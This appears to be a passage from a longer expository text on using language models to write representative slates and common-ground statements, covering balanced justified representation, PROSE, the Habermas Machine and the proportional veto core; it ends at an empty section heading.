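The usual standards for electing a set of winners assume that voters can see the full list of candidates, as Polis participants could when they voted on one another's statements. When a language model writes the statements, the candidates are all the texts it could write, and no participant can rate them all. In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a framework to address this problem in *Generative Social Choice*. They first assume that a model answers certain kinds of question perfectly, and prove that a procedure using those answers produces a representative slate, a short list of statements that together are meant to represent a group. They then test how close a real model comes to doing so.

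### When does a group deserve a statement?

If 100 people share a slate of five statements, any 20 of them make up a fifth of the group and so have a claim to one statement. That claim only matters if the 20 agree on what they would like the statement to say. Fish and colleagues formalize this idea as a standard called balanced justified representation.

Let *n* be the number of participants, *k* the number of statements on the slate, and *u*ᵢ(α) the rating that participant *i* would give statement α. A slate satisfies the standard if there is some way to give each participant one of its statements, spreading people as evenly as the numbers allow, so that no group *S* has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if there are a statement α, on or off the slate, and a rating θ for which three things hold:

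1. *S* contains at least *n*/*k* people.
2. Everyone in *S* would rate α at θ or higher.
3. Everyone in *S* rates her own statement below θ.

A group of 20 of the 100 people can complain if they would all rate some statement 3 or higher and each of them rates her own statement below 3. If even one of the 20 rates her own statement 3 or higher, the complaint fails. This protection is weak for a group of exactly 20 but stronger for larger groups. Suppose 60 people would all rate some statement 4, the highest rating. If 20 of them rated their own statements below 4, those 20 would have a valid complaint. So at most 19 can do so, and at least 41 of the 60 must have a statement they rate 4.

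An older standard, justified representation, doesn't require people to be spread evenly across the statements. It counts people as represented if they approve any statement on the slate, however many others rely on the same one. Fish and colleagues give an example with three people and a slate of three statements. Two people approve α and α′, and the third approves β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies justified representation, although it gives one person two of the three places. Balanced justified representation rejects this slate because each person must be assigned a different statement, so one of the two people who approve α would be assigned β or β′, which she doesn't approve.

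The gap between justified representation and proportional representation widens as slates get longer. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy justified representation on a slate of seven. If nearly everyone approves of at least one of the two, fewer than a seventh of the participants are left unrepresented, which is too few for the standard to require another opinion. An organiser could then fill the other five places however she liked and still truthfully say that the slate meets a recognised standard of representation.

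Some standards close this gap differently, by adding up a person's ratings for all the statements on the slate, so that large groups can claim several. Fish and colleagues reject this approach for texts. In their example, two people share a slate of two statements. Each has a statement that fits her exactly, which she rates 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two compromise statements that both people rate 2. Adding up ratings favours the two compromises, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements. An organiser who adopts it is therefore choosing an aggregation rule that shows readers distinct positions instead of looking for common ground.

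### The procedure

The procedure uses two kinds of query to a model. A discriminative query, DISC(*i*, α), asks how participant *i* would rate statement α. A generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), asks for a new statement whose *r*-th highest rating among the people in *S* is as high as possible. This means maximizing the highest rating when *r* is 1, and the lowest rating when *r* equals the size of *S*.

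With 100 people and five statements, the procedure runs like this:

1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is highest, and add it to the slate.
2. Predict how each remaining person would rate it, and give it to the 20 people with the highest ratings.
3. Remove those 20 people and start again with the rest, until nobody is left.

The nine people from the health example can show how this works. Suppose they want a slate of three statements, so each statement serves three people, and they would rate the norms as follows, from 0 to 4:

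| People | A (decline) | B (general information) | C (full answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rank A-B-C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three who rank C-B-A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Two who rank B-C-A | 0 | 4 | 3 |

In the first round, A and C each have a third-highest rating of 4, while B's is 2. If the model returns A, three of A's four supporters receive it and leave. In the second round, C has the best third-highest rating, and the three people who rank it first leave. One supporter of A and the two supporters of B remain.

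The last statement has to serve all three of them. Among the original norms, B does best, because its lowest rating from these three people is 2. But suppose the model writes a new norm, D, "give general information, but refer questions about a specific dose to a doctor", which all three would rate 3. D then becomes the last statement. The additive rule would have kept B, which gets 10 points from these three people against 9 for D. The procedure selects D because it applies the least-misery rule within each group.

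The final slate is A, C and D. Statement A already represents three people, the most it can, so its last supporter counts as represented by D, even though she prefers A.

#### Why the guarantee follows

Suppose 20 of the 100 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher. The procedure eventually removes everyone, so consider the round in which the first of these 20 leaves. All 20 were present when that round began, so the generative query could have returned their statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least θ. The statement it did return must have a 20th-highest rating at least as high. The people who leave in that round are the 20 who rate this statement highest, so they all rate it at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the original group, so the group's complaint fails.

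The argument covers every statement that anyone could write, so it is stronger than a guarantee about a fixed list of statements. It can cover them all because it assumes that the generative query finds the best of all possible statements.

The standard is looser than the procedure. Among the nine people, a slate of A, a reworded version of A, and C would also satisfy it. The two people who favour B would then have to take a refusal that they rate 0, but a complaint under the standard needs at least three people.

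### How many people must the model read at once?

In the first round, the generative query must cover all the participants, and a useful description of each one can run to hundreds of tokens. Models handle long inputs badly, so an organiser might prefer to show the model a few people at a time. Fish and colleagues prove that this can make the guarantee impossible. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee even plain justified representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people.

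One counterexample has 100 people and includes a statement that everybody approves, along with a statement for every possible set of 16 people that only those 16 approve. A model that reads 16 people at a time can return the narrow statement every time without making a mistake. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they approve, although all of them would have approved the popular one. Larger queries don't solve the problem in general. Even if each query covers up to an eighth of the participants, the number of queries a procedure needs can grow exponentially with the number of people.

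Real opinions are unlikely to look like this, since it is hard to imagine a statement that appeals to 16 arbitrary people and nobody else. Fish and colleagues use the VC dimension, a quantity from learning theory, to measure how far a set of opinions is from this bad case. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every subgroup, people's ratings of some statement separate its members from the others. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as economic, social and religious views, and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

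When this number, *d*, is finite, the model can read a random sample of participants in each round, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. The sample size needed grows in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)) and does not depend on the total number of participants, so in principle the method works for a whole country. But with five statements, *d* = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000 people, which the proof multiplies by an unspecified constant. Smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

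### How well did GPT-4 answer the queries?

Fish and colleagues tested both queries on data from 100 Americans about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Each person gave free-text answers and rated how well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly"). To test the discriminative query, the researchers gave GPT-4 one person's written answers and five ratings and had it predict the sixth. Across 600 predictions, GPT-4 was typically within one point of the true rating.

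The predictions leaned towards the middle of the scale. Fish and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the procedure only compares ratings, and shrinking them all keeps their order. That is true if the model shrinks everyone's ratings alike. If it predicts ratings closer to the middle for people who write little, their ratings will less often be among the 20 highest, and they will tend to stay until the last round, when a single statement has to represent everyone left.

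The generative query was much harder. When a single prompt asked GPT-4 for a statement, the result depended on the prompt's wording and the order in which it listed the participants. Asking for a statement that would please a small group strongly, rather than a large group moderately, made little difference. Given many people at once, GPT-4 produced bland statements, apparently because they were aimed at satisfying everyone.

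Fish and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write several candidates in each round, each based on a different selection of people, and used the predicted ratings to pick the best. They compared four ways of selecting people in 50 trials. In each trial, they drew 40 of the 100 participants at random and looked for the statement with the best 20th-highest rating. The most reliable method was to choose one person at random, find the five people who agreed most with that person, and ask for a statement for those six. All the statements produced this way had predicted ratings above 2.7. But this method produced the best of the four candidates in only about a third of the trials, so the other methods were worth keeping.

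These trials rank the methods against each other, but they don't show how far the best candidate was from the best possible statement. Nobody knows what that statement is, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also never rated the new statements; the ratings came from the same model that picked the winner.

### The study on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues ran the complete procedure on opinions from the same 100 people, with funding from OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI. They recruited the participants online to match the American population by age, gender and race. Before writing their answers, participants read background material and considered three scenarios in which a chatbot might personalise its reply. The procedure then produced five statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example.

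One statement was that users should control how much the chatbot adapts to them, and another was that they should choose whether it remembers their data. Two more were about privacy, security and consent. The remaining statement was that a chatbot must not give false or misleading information.

Four of the five statements therefore make similar points. A method that aimed for variety would have avoided this, but a proportional one should repeat a theme if enough people share it. Fish and colleagues read the answers themselves and found that 72 of the 100 people had mentioned privacy or user control, although the introductory material had raised neither. That share is roughly in line with four statements out of five.

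Other concerns were less well represented. Thirty-five people worried that a chatbot's information could lead directly to harm, more than enough to justify a statement if they agreed on one. The slate addresses this worry only in the truthfulness statement, which uses medical advice as its example. This does not necessarily violate the standard, because many of the 35 may have liked a privacy or truthfulness statement as much as one about harm.

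To check the slate, Fish and colleagues recruited another 100 people, who rated the five statements on the same scale. They then assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest total rating. Seventy-five people rated their assigned statement as capturing their opinion "perfectly", 18 rated it "mostly", and seven gave lower ratings. Even though the groups had to be equal in size, everyone got a statement they liked at least as much as any other on the slate.

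These are human ratings, so the limit they place on how bad the slate can be does not depend on a model. A valid complaint requires 20 people who would all gain from the same new statement. The 75 people who gave the highest rating cannot gain, so the 20 would have to come from the other 25. At least 13 of the 20 would already have answered "mostly", so all 20 would have to rate the new statement "perfectly". The seven least satisfied people had varied reasons. For example, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices, while three thought the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the risks. It is hard to picture a single statement that would please both groups.

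The figure of 93 out of 100 is less informative about the method, because opinions on the topic turned out to be close together and the study had no rival slate for comparison. It counts the people who found that at least one of five statements mostly fitted their views. GPT-4 had written the six example statements without seeing any participant's answers. One was that chatbots should always let users opt out of personalisation, and 49 of the first 100 people gave it the rating "perfectly". Fish and colleagues caution against comparing ratings between the two surveys, because people in the first had spent much longer thinking about the subject. Still, five generic statements from GPT-4 might also have satisfied most of the second sample.

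### What remains when the answers are only roughly right

The original proof needs perfect answers, which no model gives. In 2025, Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia worked out what survives when the answers contain errors, in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They use a slightly different generative query, which asks for the statement that the most people would rate at or above a chosen level, within a limit on its length. They then allow four kinds of error:

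- Predicted ratings may be off by up to β levels.
- The model's statement may have only a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would have.
- Those supporters may rate it up to δ levels lower than the query demanded.
- The model may search only among statements shorter than the limit, as if the limit were a share μ of its real value. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia added this because GPT-4o often wrote less than the prompt allowed.

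The new procedure still provably rules out the worst complaints. A group can have a valid complaint only if it is less than 1/(γμ) times the usual size or if its members would gain too little from a new statement. The gain is large enough only if all members rate the new statement at or above some shared level that is more than 2β + δ levels above the rating each member gives her present statement.

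Suppose the only errors are that predicted ratings can be off by one level on the scale from 0 to 4, and that the statements the model finds can have as little as 80% of the best possible support. If 25 of the 100 people would all rate some statement 4, then at least one of them is guaranteed to get a statement they rate 2 or higher. With perfect answers, a group of 20 would be enough, and at least one member would be guaranteed a statement they rate 4.

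Prediction errors count twice because they can affect the result in two ways. The model may underestimate how much supporters of a good statement like it, so the procedure passes over that statement and accepts one at a lower level of approval. The model may also overestimate how much someone likes the statement she receives.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also prove that no other procedure can do better on this part of the bound. Their procedure is close to the best possible on the size of the group, and it gets closer as the slate grows.

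The bound is weak because β has to cover every prediction, including the worst. A single prediction that misses by two levels raises β to 2. The permitted loss is then four levels, which is the whole scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. GPT-4's predictions in the chatbot study were *typically* within one level, which is not enough to keep β at 1. One bad guess among thousands would hardly spoil a real slate, but a worst-case bound does not reflect how rare such errors are. In simulations with 60 artificial participants whose true preferences were known exactly, the slates were much more proportional than the theory guarantees.

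### A budget of words

Fixing the number of statements can leave small groups unrepresented. With five statements for 100 people, a concern that 15 people share is not guaranteed a place. The set can also become very long, since nothing limits the length of each statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia instead limit the total number of words and give each participant an equal share of them. A group can claim a statement if its members' combined shares cover the statement's length.

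On a slate of five statements, the five people who raised the risk for kidney patients would need 15 allies. If the slate is instead limited to 200 words, each of the 100 participants controls two words, so the five together control ten. That is enough for the nine-word sentence "A normal dose can harm people with kidney disease." If all five would give that sentence the top rating, a slate violates the standard when it gives each of them something they rate lower.

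A word budget also prevents a slate from giving equal space to unequal groups. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. Two statements of the same length, one for each side, would include everyone's opinion, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The balanced standard in effect requires coverage in proportion to support, so nine-tenths of the words must go to the nine.

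#### PROSE

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia built a working version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), with GPT-4o answering both kinds of query. It needs only a text from each participant and a word limit. To write a candidate statement, it compares the texts numerically to find people with similar views, then asks GPT-4o for a statement that those people could agree on. The same prompts and settings produced all four test slates. An organiser who adopted PROSE unchanged would have far fewer choices to make after seeing the opinions.

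Three of the four test sets each contained 80 online medicine reviews, with a limit of 160 words. Two of these sets covered birth control and one covered obesity. PROSE saw the text of each review but not its star rating. The fourth set contained suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, for improving their city, with a limit of 164 words. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia selected the contents of all four sets rather than using natural samples. They evened out the star ratings in the review sets, because more than 70% of the original obesity reviews gave 9 or 10 out of 10, and they picked the residents by hand so that their suggestions overlapped.

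The researchers compared PROSE with four alternatives. One was a version of PROSE limited to five statements of any length, similar to the original procedure. Another sorted the texts into clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. A third gave GPT-4o all the texts in one prompt and asked for a proportional slate. The last gave GPT-4o only the topic and the word limit.

The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their own statement. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that would give some group a valid complaint.

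| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with all texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
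| One prompt with no texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE came first in every case, with average ratings 6% to 40% higher than those of the alternatives. The comparison with a single prompt is the most useful for organisers, since many of them would otherwise paste everything into a chatbot and ask for a proportional summary. On the birth control reviews with even ratings, 65% of the test statements exposed a flaw in the slate that the single prompt produced.

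But no human rated any of these slates. Every figure in the table is based on GPT-4o's predictions of what each reviewer or resident would think. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia didn't want to evaluate PROSE with the same predictions it used to choose statements, so they used a different and more expensive prompt, in which GPT-4o reasons before it gives a rating. They report that the two sets of predictions had a fairly low correlation. That makes the evaluation more independent, but both prompts are supposed to estimate the same people's preferences, so at least one of them is doing it poorly. The test statements also came from PROSE's own runs, so it had already compared many of them with the ones it chose, which may have inflated its results.

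Taken at face value, the table also shows that PROSE's own slates fail the exact standard in all four cases, since a single valid complaint violates it. This is consistent with the theorem for approximate answers, which permits complaints from groups that are too small or would gain too little. But an organiser who used PROSE could not tell participants that their slate satisfies balanced justified representation.

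On the obesity reviews, a prompt that contained no reviews scored 3.15 and PROSE scored 3.39, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). GPT-4o could apparently guess most of what the reviewers would say. On the Bowling Green data, where people had local complaints, the same approach did worst of all.

### Choosing among statements that people wrote

A group can avoid the generative query by selecting from the participants' own statements. The list of candidates is then finite, and a program can check each one for possible complaints. In February 2026, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet compared several selection methods on six questions about the right to protest, each with between 105 and 307 American participants. They focused on two divisive questions, where more than a fifth of the participants approved of none of five opinions picked at random.

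When only two or three opinions could be chosen, methods based on justified representation left the fewest people unrepresented. The best was usually a new method that spreads people evenly over the chosen opinions and avoids near-duplicates. Choosing the opinions with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse, because the most popular opinions tend to have the same supporters. A bridging method, which selects opinions that every political group approves, did better than choosing by approvals but usually worse than the representation methods, and it requires data on each participant's politics. When more opinions could be chosen, the representation methods had less of an advantage, and a method that selected for variety sometimes represented more people than the plain and balanced versions of justified representation.

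Although people wrote the opinions, these results still relied on predictions, because participants had voted on only a few of one another's opinions and a model had filled in the rest of the votes. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet therefore repeated the comparison with complete approval votes from a British online citizens' assembly and found the same pattern.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet's results show how certain algorithms behave but do not test the guarantee. They state a stricter version of balanced justified representation, under which any opinion that *n*/*k* people approve must be on the slate, with at least one of those people assigned to it. If everyone approves six opinions and the slate has five places, no slate can comply. Fish and colleagues' version avoids this because a person who already has a statement she likes just as much has no complaint. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet also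 used a fast approximation because an exact check would take too long for large groups, so even a slate from their balanced method may fail the standard.

### How much does the guarantee cover?

The procedure of Fish and colleagues is proven not to pass over any group of 20 people if the model predicts everyone's ratings correctly and finds the best possible statement in each round. Neither condition holds exactly. Until real people rate the slate, the guarantee also applies only to predicted ratings.

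Fish and colleagues reply that results of this kind are "future-proof". The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so as models answer the queries more reliably, the same procedure comes closer to meeting its guarantee without a new proof. This is a good answer for predicted ratings, because an organiser can measure the improvement by having the model predict ratings that people have already given.

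The guarantee is less convincing for the generative query. A better model will probably write better statements, but nobody can measure how far they fall short of the best one. Suppose 20 of the 100 people would all give the highest rating to a statement that combines two concerns in a way the model never tries. The model instead divides them among statements that they would rate 2. Every check that uses only the model's own candidates will pass, because the statement those 20 people would prefer isn't among them. Blair and Larson raise a related objection, that the model keeps agenda control.

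Complaints of this kind are hard to rule out, but someone can prove one by writing the missing statement and finding 20 people who would all rate it above a certain level and their present statements below it. An organiser could publish the slate, show which statement represents each person, accept rival statements for a few weeks, and have participants rate them. Failure to find a rival with enough support would be better evidence that none exists than a model's answer would be. Fish and colleagues suggest going further by replacing each generative query with a round in which people and models both propose statements and participants vote on them. They accept that this would sacrifice some of the method's main advantage, its ability to include far more people than could deliberate together.

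Even a perfectly proportional slate doesn't settle which statement a group should follow. The slate for the nine people in the health example is A, C and D, but an AI system cannot refuse to discuss a dose, give it in full and refer the user to a doctor at the same time. A slate is right for reporting what people think, but a group that needs a single norm has to apply another standard to the slate, such as the proportional veto core.

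## Can a single model-written statement be guaranteed to be common ground?

A group that needs one norm must find a single statement that people on every side can accept. The best-known system for writing such statements is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports trials with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

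### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never talk to each other. Each communicates privately with the machine, as the parties to a dispute sometimes do with a human mediator. The procedure has five steps, and the number of drafts comes from Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*:

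1. Each participant spends five minutes writing her opinion, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model writes 16 drafts of a group statement, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the participants' predicted rankings. The machine does this four times, which gives four winning statements.
3. The participants rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner again.
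4. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques and the original opinions to write revised statements.
5. The participants rank the revised statements, and the Schulze method picks one. They then say whether they prefer it to the first winner.

Before the participants rank anything, the machine has written 64 drafts, and predicted rankings have eliminated 60 of them. This simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

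The Schulze method compares every pair of statements and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it finds chains of head-to-head wins from one statement to another and rates each chain by its narrowest win. It then picks a statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, as the two wordings of norm A did under plurality. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, gives a second reason for the rule, which is that it resists strategic voting.

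### What the trials found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

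The critiques also helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into the revised statement, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to represent the British population, showed a similar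 rise.

The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the initial minority in 20% to 26%. People therefore moved towards the majority more often than away from it, so less division does not mean that the sides met in the middle. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

#### Estimating the minority's influence

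Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and each group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they drew a line in this space from "disagree" to "agree" and recorded where every text fell along it. They modelled the group statement's position as a weighted average of the majority and minority positions. For example, if the majority's opinions were at 0.8 and the minority's at −0.6, a statement at about 0.39 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

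The minority's weight in the first statements was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group (29%). The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise in the first statement.

These figures are evidence that the machine does not routinely ignore minorities, but they are approximate. A text's position on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer reported agreeing or disagreeing. The line also measures which side a statement takes, not whose reasons it includes. Most importantly, the weights are averages over many discussions. A machine that gave minorities a weight of 0.58 in half its statements and none in the rest would also average 0.29.

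### A narrow majority and an insulting draft

Chooi and colleagues argue that claiming to have found common ground requires a guarantee that holds for every group, not just good results on average. They object to the Schulze method because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else.

In one example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. Participants consider the neutral drafts interchangeable, and a slight majority, say 51 of 100, prefers the insulting one. The insulting draft then beats each neutral draft by 51 to 49, so the Schulze method picks it. Because the method is immune to duplicates, the 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one would.

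The insulting draft would also win under most familiar voting rules. It is the Condorcet winner and has the most first-place rankings. It even wins the Borda count, by 5,049 points to 4,949, if tied drafts share their points.

The Habermas Machine offers some protection against this outcome, since the 49 could object to the statement in their critiques and the next round might remove the insult. But the procedure doesn't require its removal, and the same majority could vote for the insult again.

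The machine's designers could change its voting rule without rebuilding the rest. An earlier version used ratings instead of rankings, and its designers tried rules ranging from the additive rule to the least-misery rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the voting rule as a possible way to deliberately amplify minority voices. Chooi and colleagues propose a specific standard for how much influence each group should have.

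### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates. It gives every coalition of voters blocking power that grows with the coalition's size. A coalition that makes up a share *x* of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *x* of the possible statements to that one. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

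If ten statements are equally likely, 30% of the participants can block one of them when they all prefer the same eight others to it. Seven others would not be enough, because the share they prefer must be more than 70%.

If A, B and C are equally likely, B is the only norm in the core for the nine people in the health example. Any four people can block a norm that they all rank last. Five people rank A last and four rank C last, so both are blocked. Nobody ranks B last, so blocking it would take seven people who all prefer the same other norm, and no seven people do.

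In the example with the insult, the 49 people who object can block it because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it, and they need to prefer more than 51%. Even two of them could block it. The 51 who like the insult cannot block a neutral draft, because they prefer only 1% of the drafts to it and would need to prefer more than 49%.

This standard gives very small groups little protection. The five people in 100 who raised the risk to kidney patients can block a statement only if they consider it worse than more than 95% of what the model would write. Still, the standard protects any set of people who agree, whereas the scoring in Collective Constitutional AI protected only the two opinion groups that the software had identified.

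#### The approximate version

Moulin's definition counts candidates, which doesn't work for all the texts a model could write. Chooi and colleagues therefore weight statements by how likely the model is to produce them. Let μ(*S*) be the probability that the model's next draft belongs to the set *S*. A coalition *T* among *n* participants can block statement *a* if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to *a*, and

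μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

ε is a tolerance. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact standard, and a larger ε makes blocking harder. In the example with ten statements, blocking one at a tolerance of 0.1 requires 30% of the participants to prefer all nine others.

Without a tolerance, there may be no acceptable statement. For example, there could be an endless series of statements, each of which everyone prefers to the one before. The participants could then jointly block any statement by pointing to the next one, even if the model would rarely write it. With any tolerance above zero, the core always contains at least one statement, and a random draft belongs to it with a probability of at least ε.

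### Finding a statement in the core

To find such a statement, the model writes a large number of drafts. A program picks a participant at random, and she strikes out the draft she likes least. The program repeats this step until one draft remains, and it may pick the same participant more than once.

An example with ten drafts shows why this works. Nine voters each strike one draft, which leaves one. Three of them, a third of the voters, could object to the last draft only if they all preferred the same seven drafts to it. But each of them could have struck the last draft and instead struck one she liked less. The three drafts they struck and the last draft can't be among those they all prefer, so they can all prefer at most six.

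This argument covers only the drafts and voters in the sample. Chooi and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough, the last draft is very likely to be in the approximate core for the whole population and every statement the model might write. The required sample size grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population or on what the model tends to write. They also prove that no other method can succeed with substantially fewer queries in the worst case.

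For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% reliability, the formula still gives about 10,800 drafts and almost as many strikes. No person can find the worst of thousands of drafts. If participants compared two drafts at a time instead, the simplest version of the procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. At this scale, a model has to predict participants' answers, so the guarantee applies to their predicted preferences.

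Producing a good statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying which draft is good. At the same tolerance and reliability, 30 drafts are enough to include one in the approximate core. Even the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts would include one at least 81% of the time.

Recognising it is harder. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a model writes only two statements, each preferred by half the participants. If the model writes the first one 51.1% of the time, the people who prefer it can block the second. If it writes the first one 48.9% of the time, the people who prefer the second can block the first. Both statements will appear within a few drafts, but it takes several thousand drafts to tell which one the model writes more often.

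A group can get a smaller guarantee from its members' own rankings, without any predictions. Chooi and colleagues suggest giving the Habermas Machine a voting rule that always picks from the core. If such a rule replaced the Schulze method in the vote on the final four statements, any two of the five participants could block a statement that both ranked last. Under the Schulze method, the other three could impose that statement by ranking it first. The guarantee would cover only those four statements.

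### How the voting rules compared

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini simulated 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each rule then chose a statement using a random sample of 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers also had a GPT model write new statements from different amounts of information.

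The table shows the smallest tolerance, in percentage points, at which the chosen statement belongs to the core for all 100 people. Lower values are better, and zero means no coalition could block the statement. The averages use the published results for each topic.

| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics | Abortion, conservatives only | Average, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
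| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 1.28 | – | – |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.80 | 17.51 | 7.51 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 1.03 | 1.01 | 27.75 | 7.29 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.31 | 23.13 | 6.14 |
| GPT, given statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.54 | 19.80 | 4.90 |
| GPT, given the topic and descriptions of 20 people | 0.30 | 0.56 | 10.65 | 2.18 |

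The veto rule always picks from the core of its sample, so it was bound to do well on this measure. The useful finding is that 20 people and 20 statements were enough, far fewer than the theory requires. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, presumably because a statement can get the most first-place rankings even if many people strongly dislike it.

The Schulze method's score is about ten times that of the veto rule, but below half a percentage point. On average, the strongest coalition against its winner would barely have passed the exact threshold. These results support only the original objection, that nothing prevents the Schulze method from picking a divisive statement, and do not suggest that it often does. The rules ranked in the same order on a public collection of real preference data, where each rule could use all the votes.

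GPT wrote reasonably good statements for a mixed population, even when it was given only the topic. Chooi and colleagues conclude that what a language model treats as common ground matches the veto core well, but the results for conservatives suggest that GPT writes what would suit the general public, whoever is in the group. When all the voters were conservative and GPT was given only the topic, its statement on abortion scored 27.75, worse than a random statement. Adding descriptions of the voters helped, but its score on abortion was still about 80 times that of the veto rule.

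A GPT model generated all the preferences in the table, and real people may disagree in ways that it doesn't reproduce. The low scores for statements written by GPT are especially hard to interpret, because a related model generated the simulated people's preferences about them.

### The guarantee depends on what the model tends to write

In the proportional veto core, whether a coalition can block a statement depends on its size and on how often the model would write something its members like better. Changing the model or the prompt can therefore change which statements count as common ground. Suppose the model can write ten statements, and 30% of the participants prefer only six of them to the one being considered. To block it, they need the model to write those six more than 70% of the time. They can't if all ten statements are equally likely, since the six then appear 60% of the time,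 but they can if the model writes the six 75% of the time.

In the health example, the core is just as sensitive to how often the model writes each norm. When the model is equally likely to write any of the three, B is the only norm in the core. If it instead writes A more than five-ninths of the time, the four people who prefer A can now block B, and the five who rank A last can no longer block A. A is then the only norm in the core, although nobody's ranking has changed.

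The Schulze method therefore ignores repeated drafts, which lets the insulting draft win against 99 neutral ones. The veto core gives repetition a lot of weight, which is a problem when a model has a political slant and writes most of its drafts from one side, because that side gains more power to block.

Good but unusual ideas also have little influence on the core. Suppose the model writes an excellent compromise only 1% of the time, and 99 of 100 people prefer it to everything else. Those 99 people can't use this preference to block another draft, because they would need to prefer more than 1% of the drafts to it. The compromise is in the core, but so are statements that almost everyone likes less. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among the statements in the core with another rule, such as the Borda count, which would pick the compromise in this case.

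Treating all texts as equally likely would not solve the problem, because an idea that can be phrased in a million ways would count a million times. Chooi and colleagues say that the participants must find the distribution of drafts broadly acceptable. They mention the option of using a base model, which may be more politically moderate but less coherent. They also suggest picking a participant at random and having the model write from that person's point of view, as they did in their experiment.

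The second option is easier to defend because it gives each participant an equal share in setting the standard. But it depends on the model portraying people accurately, and simulated citizens tend to resemble one another more than real ones do. An organiser could avoid this problem by using statements the participants wrote themselves, but that would exclude any compromise that only the model would have produced.

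### Building a statement token by token

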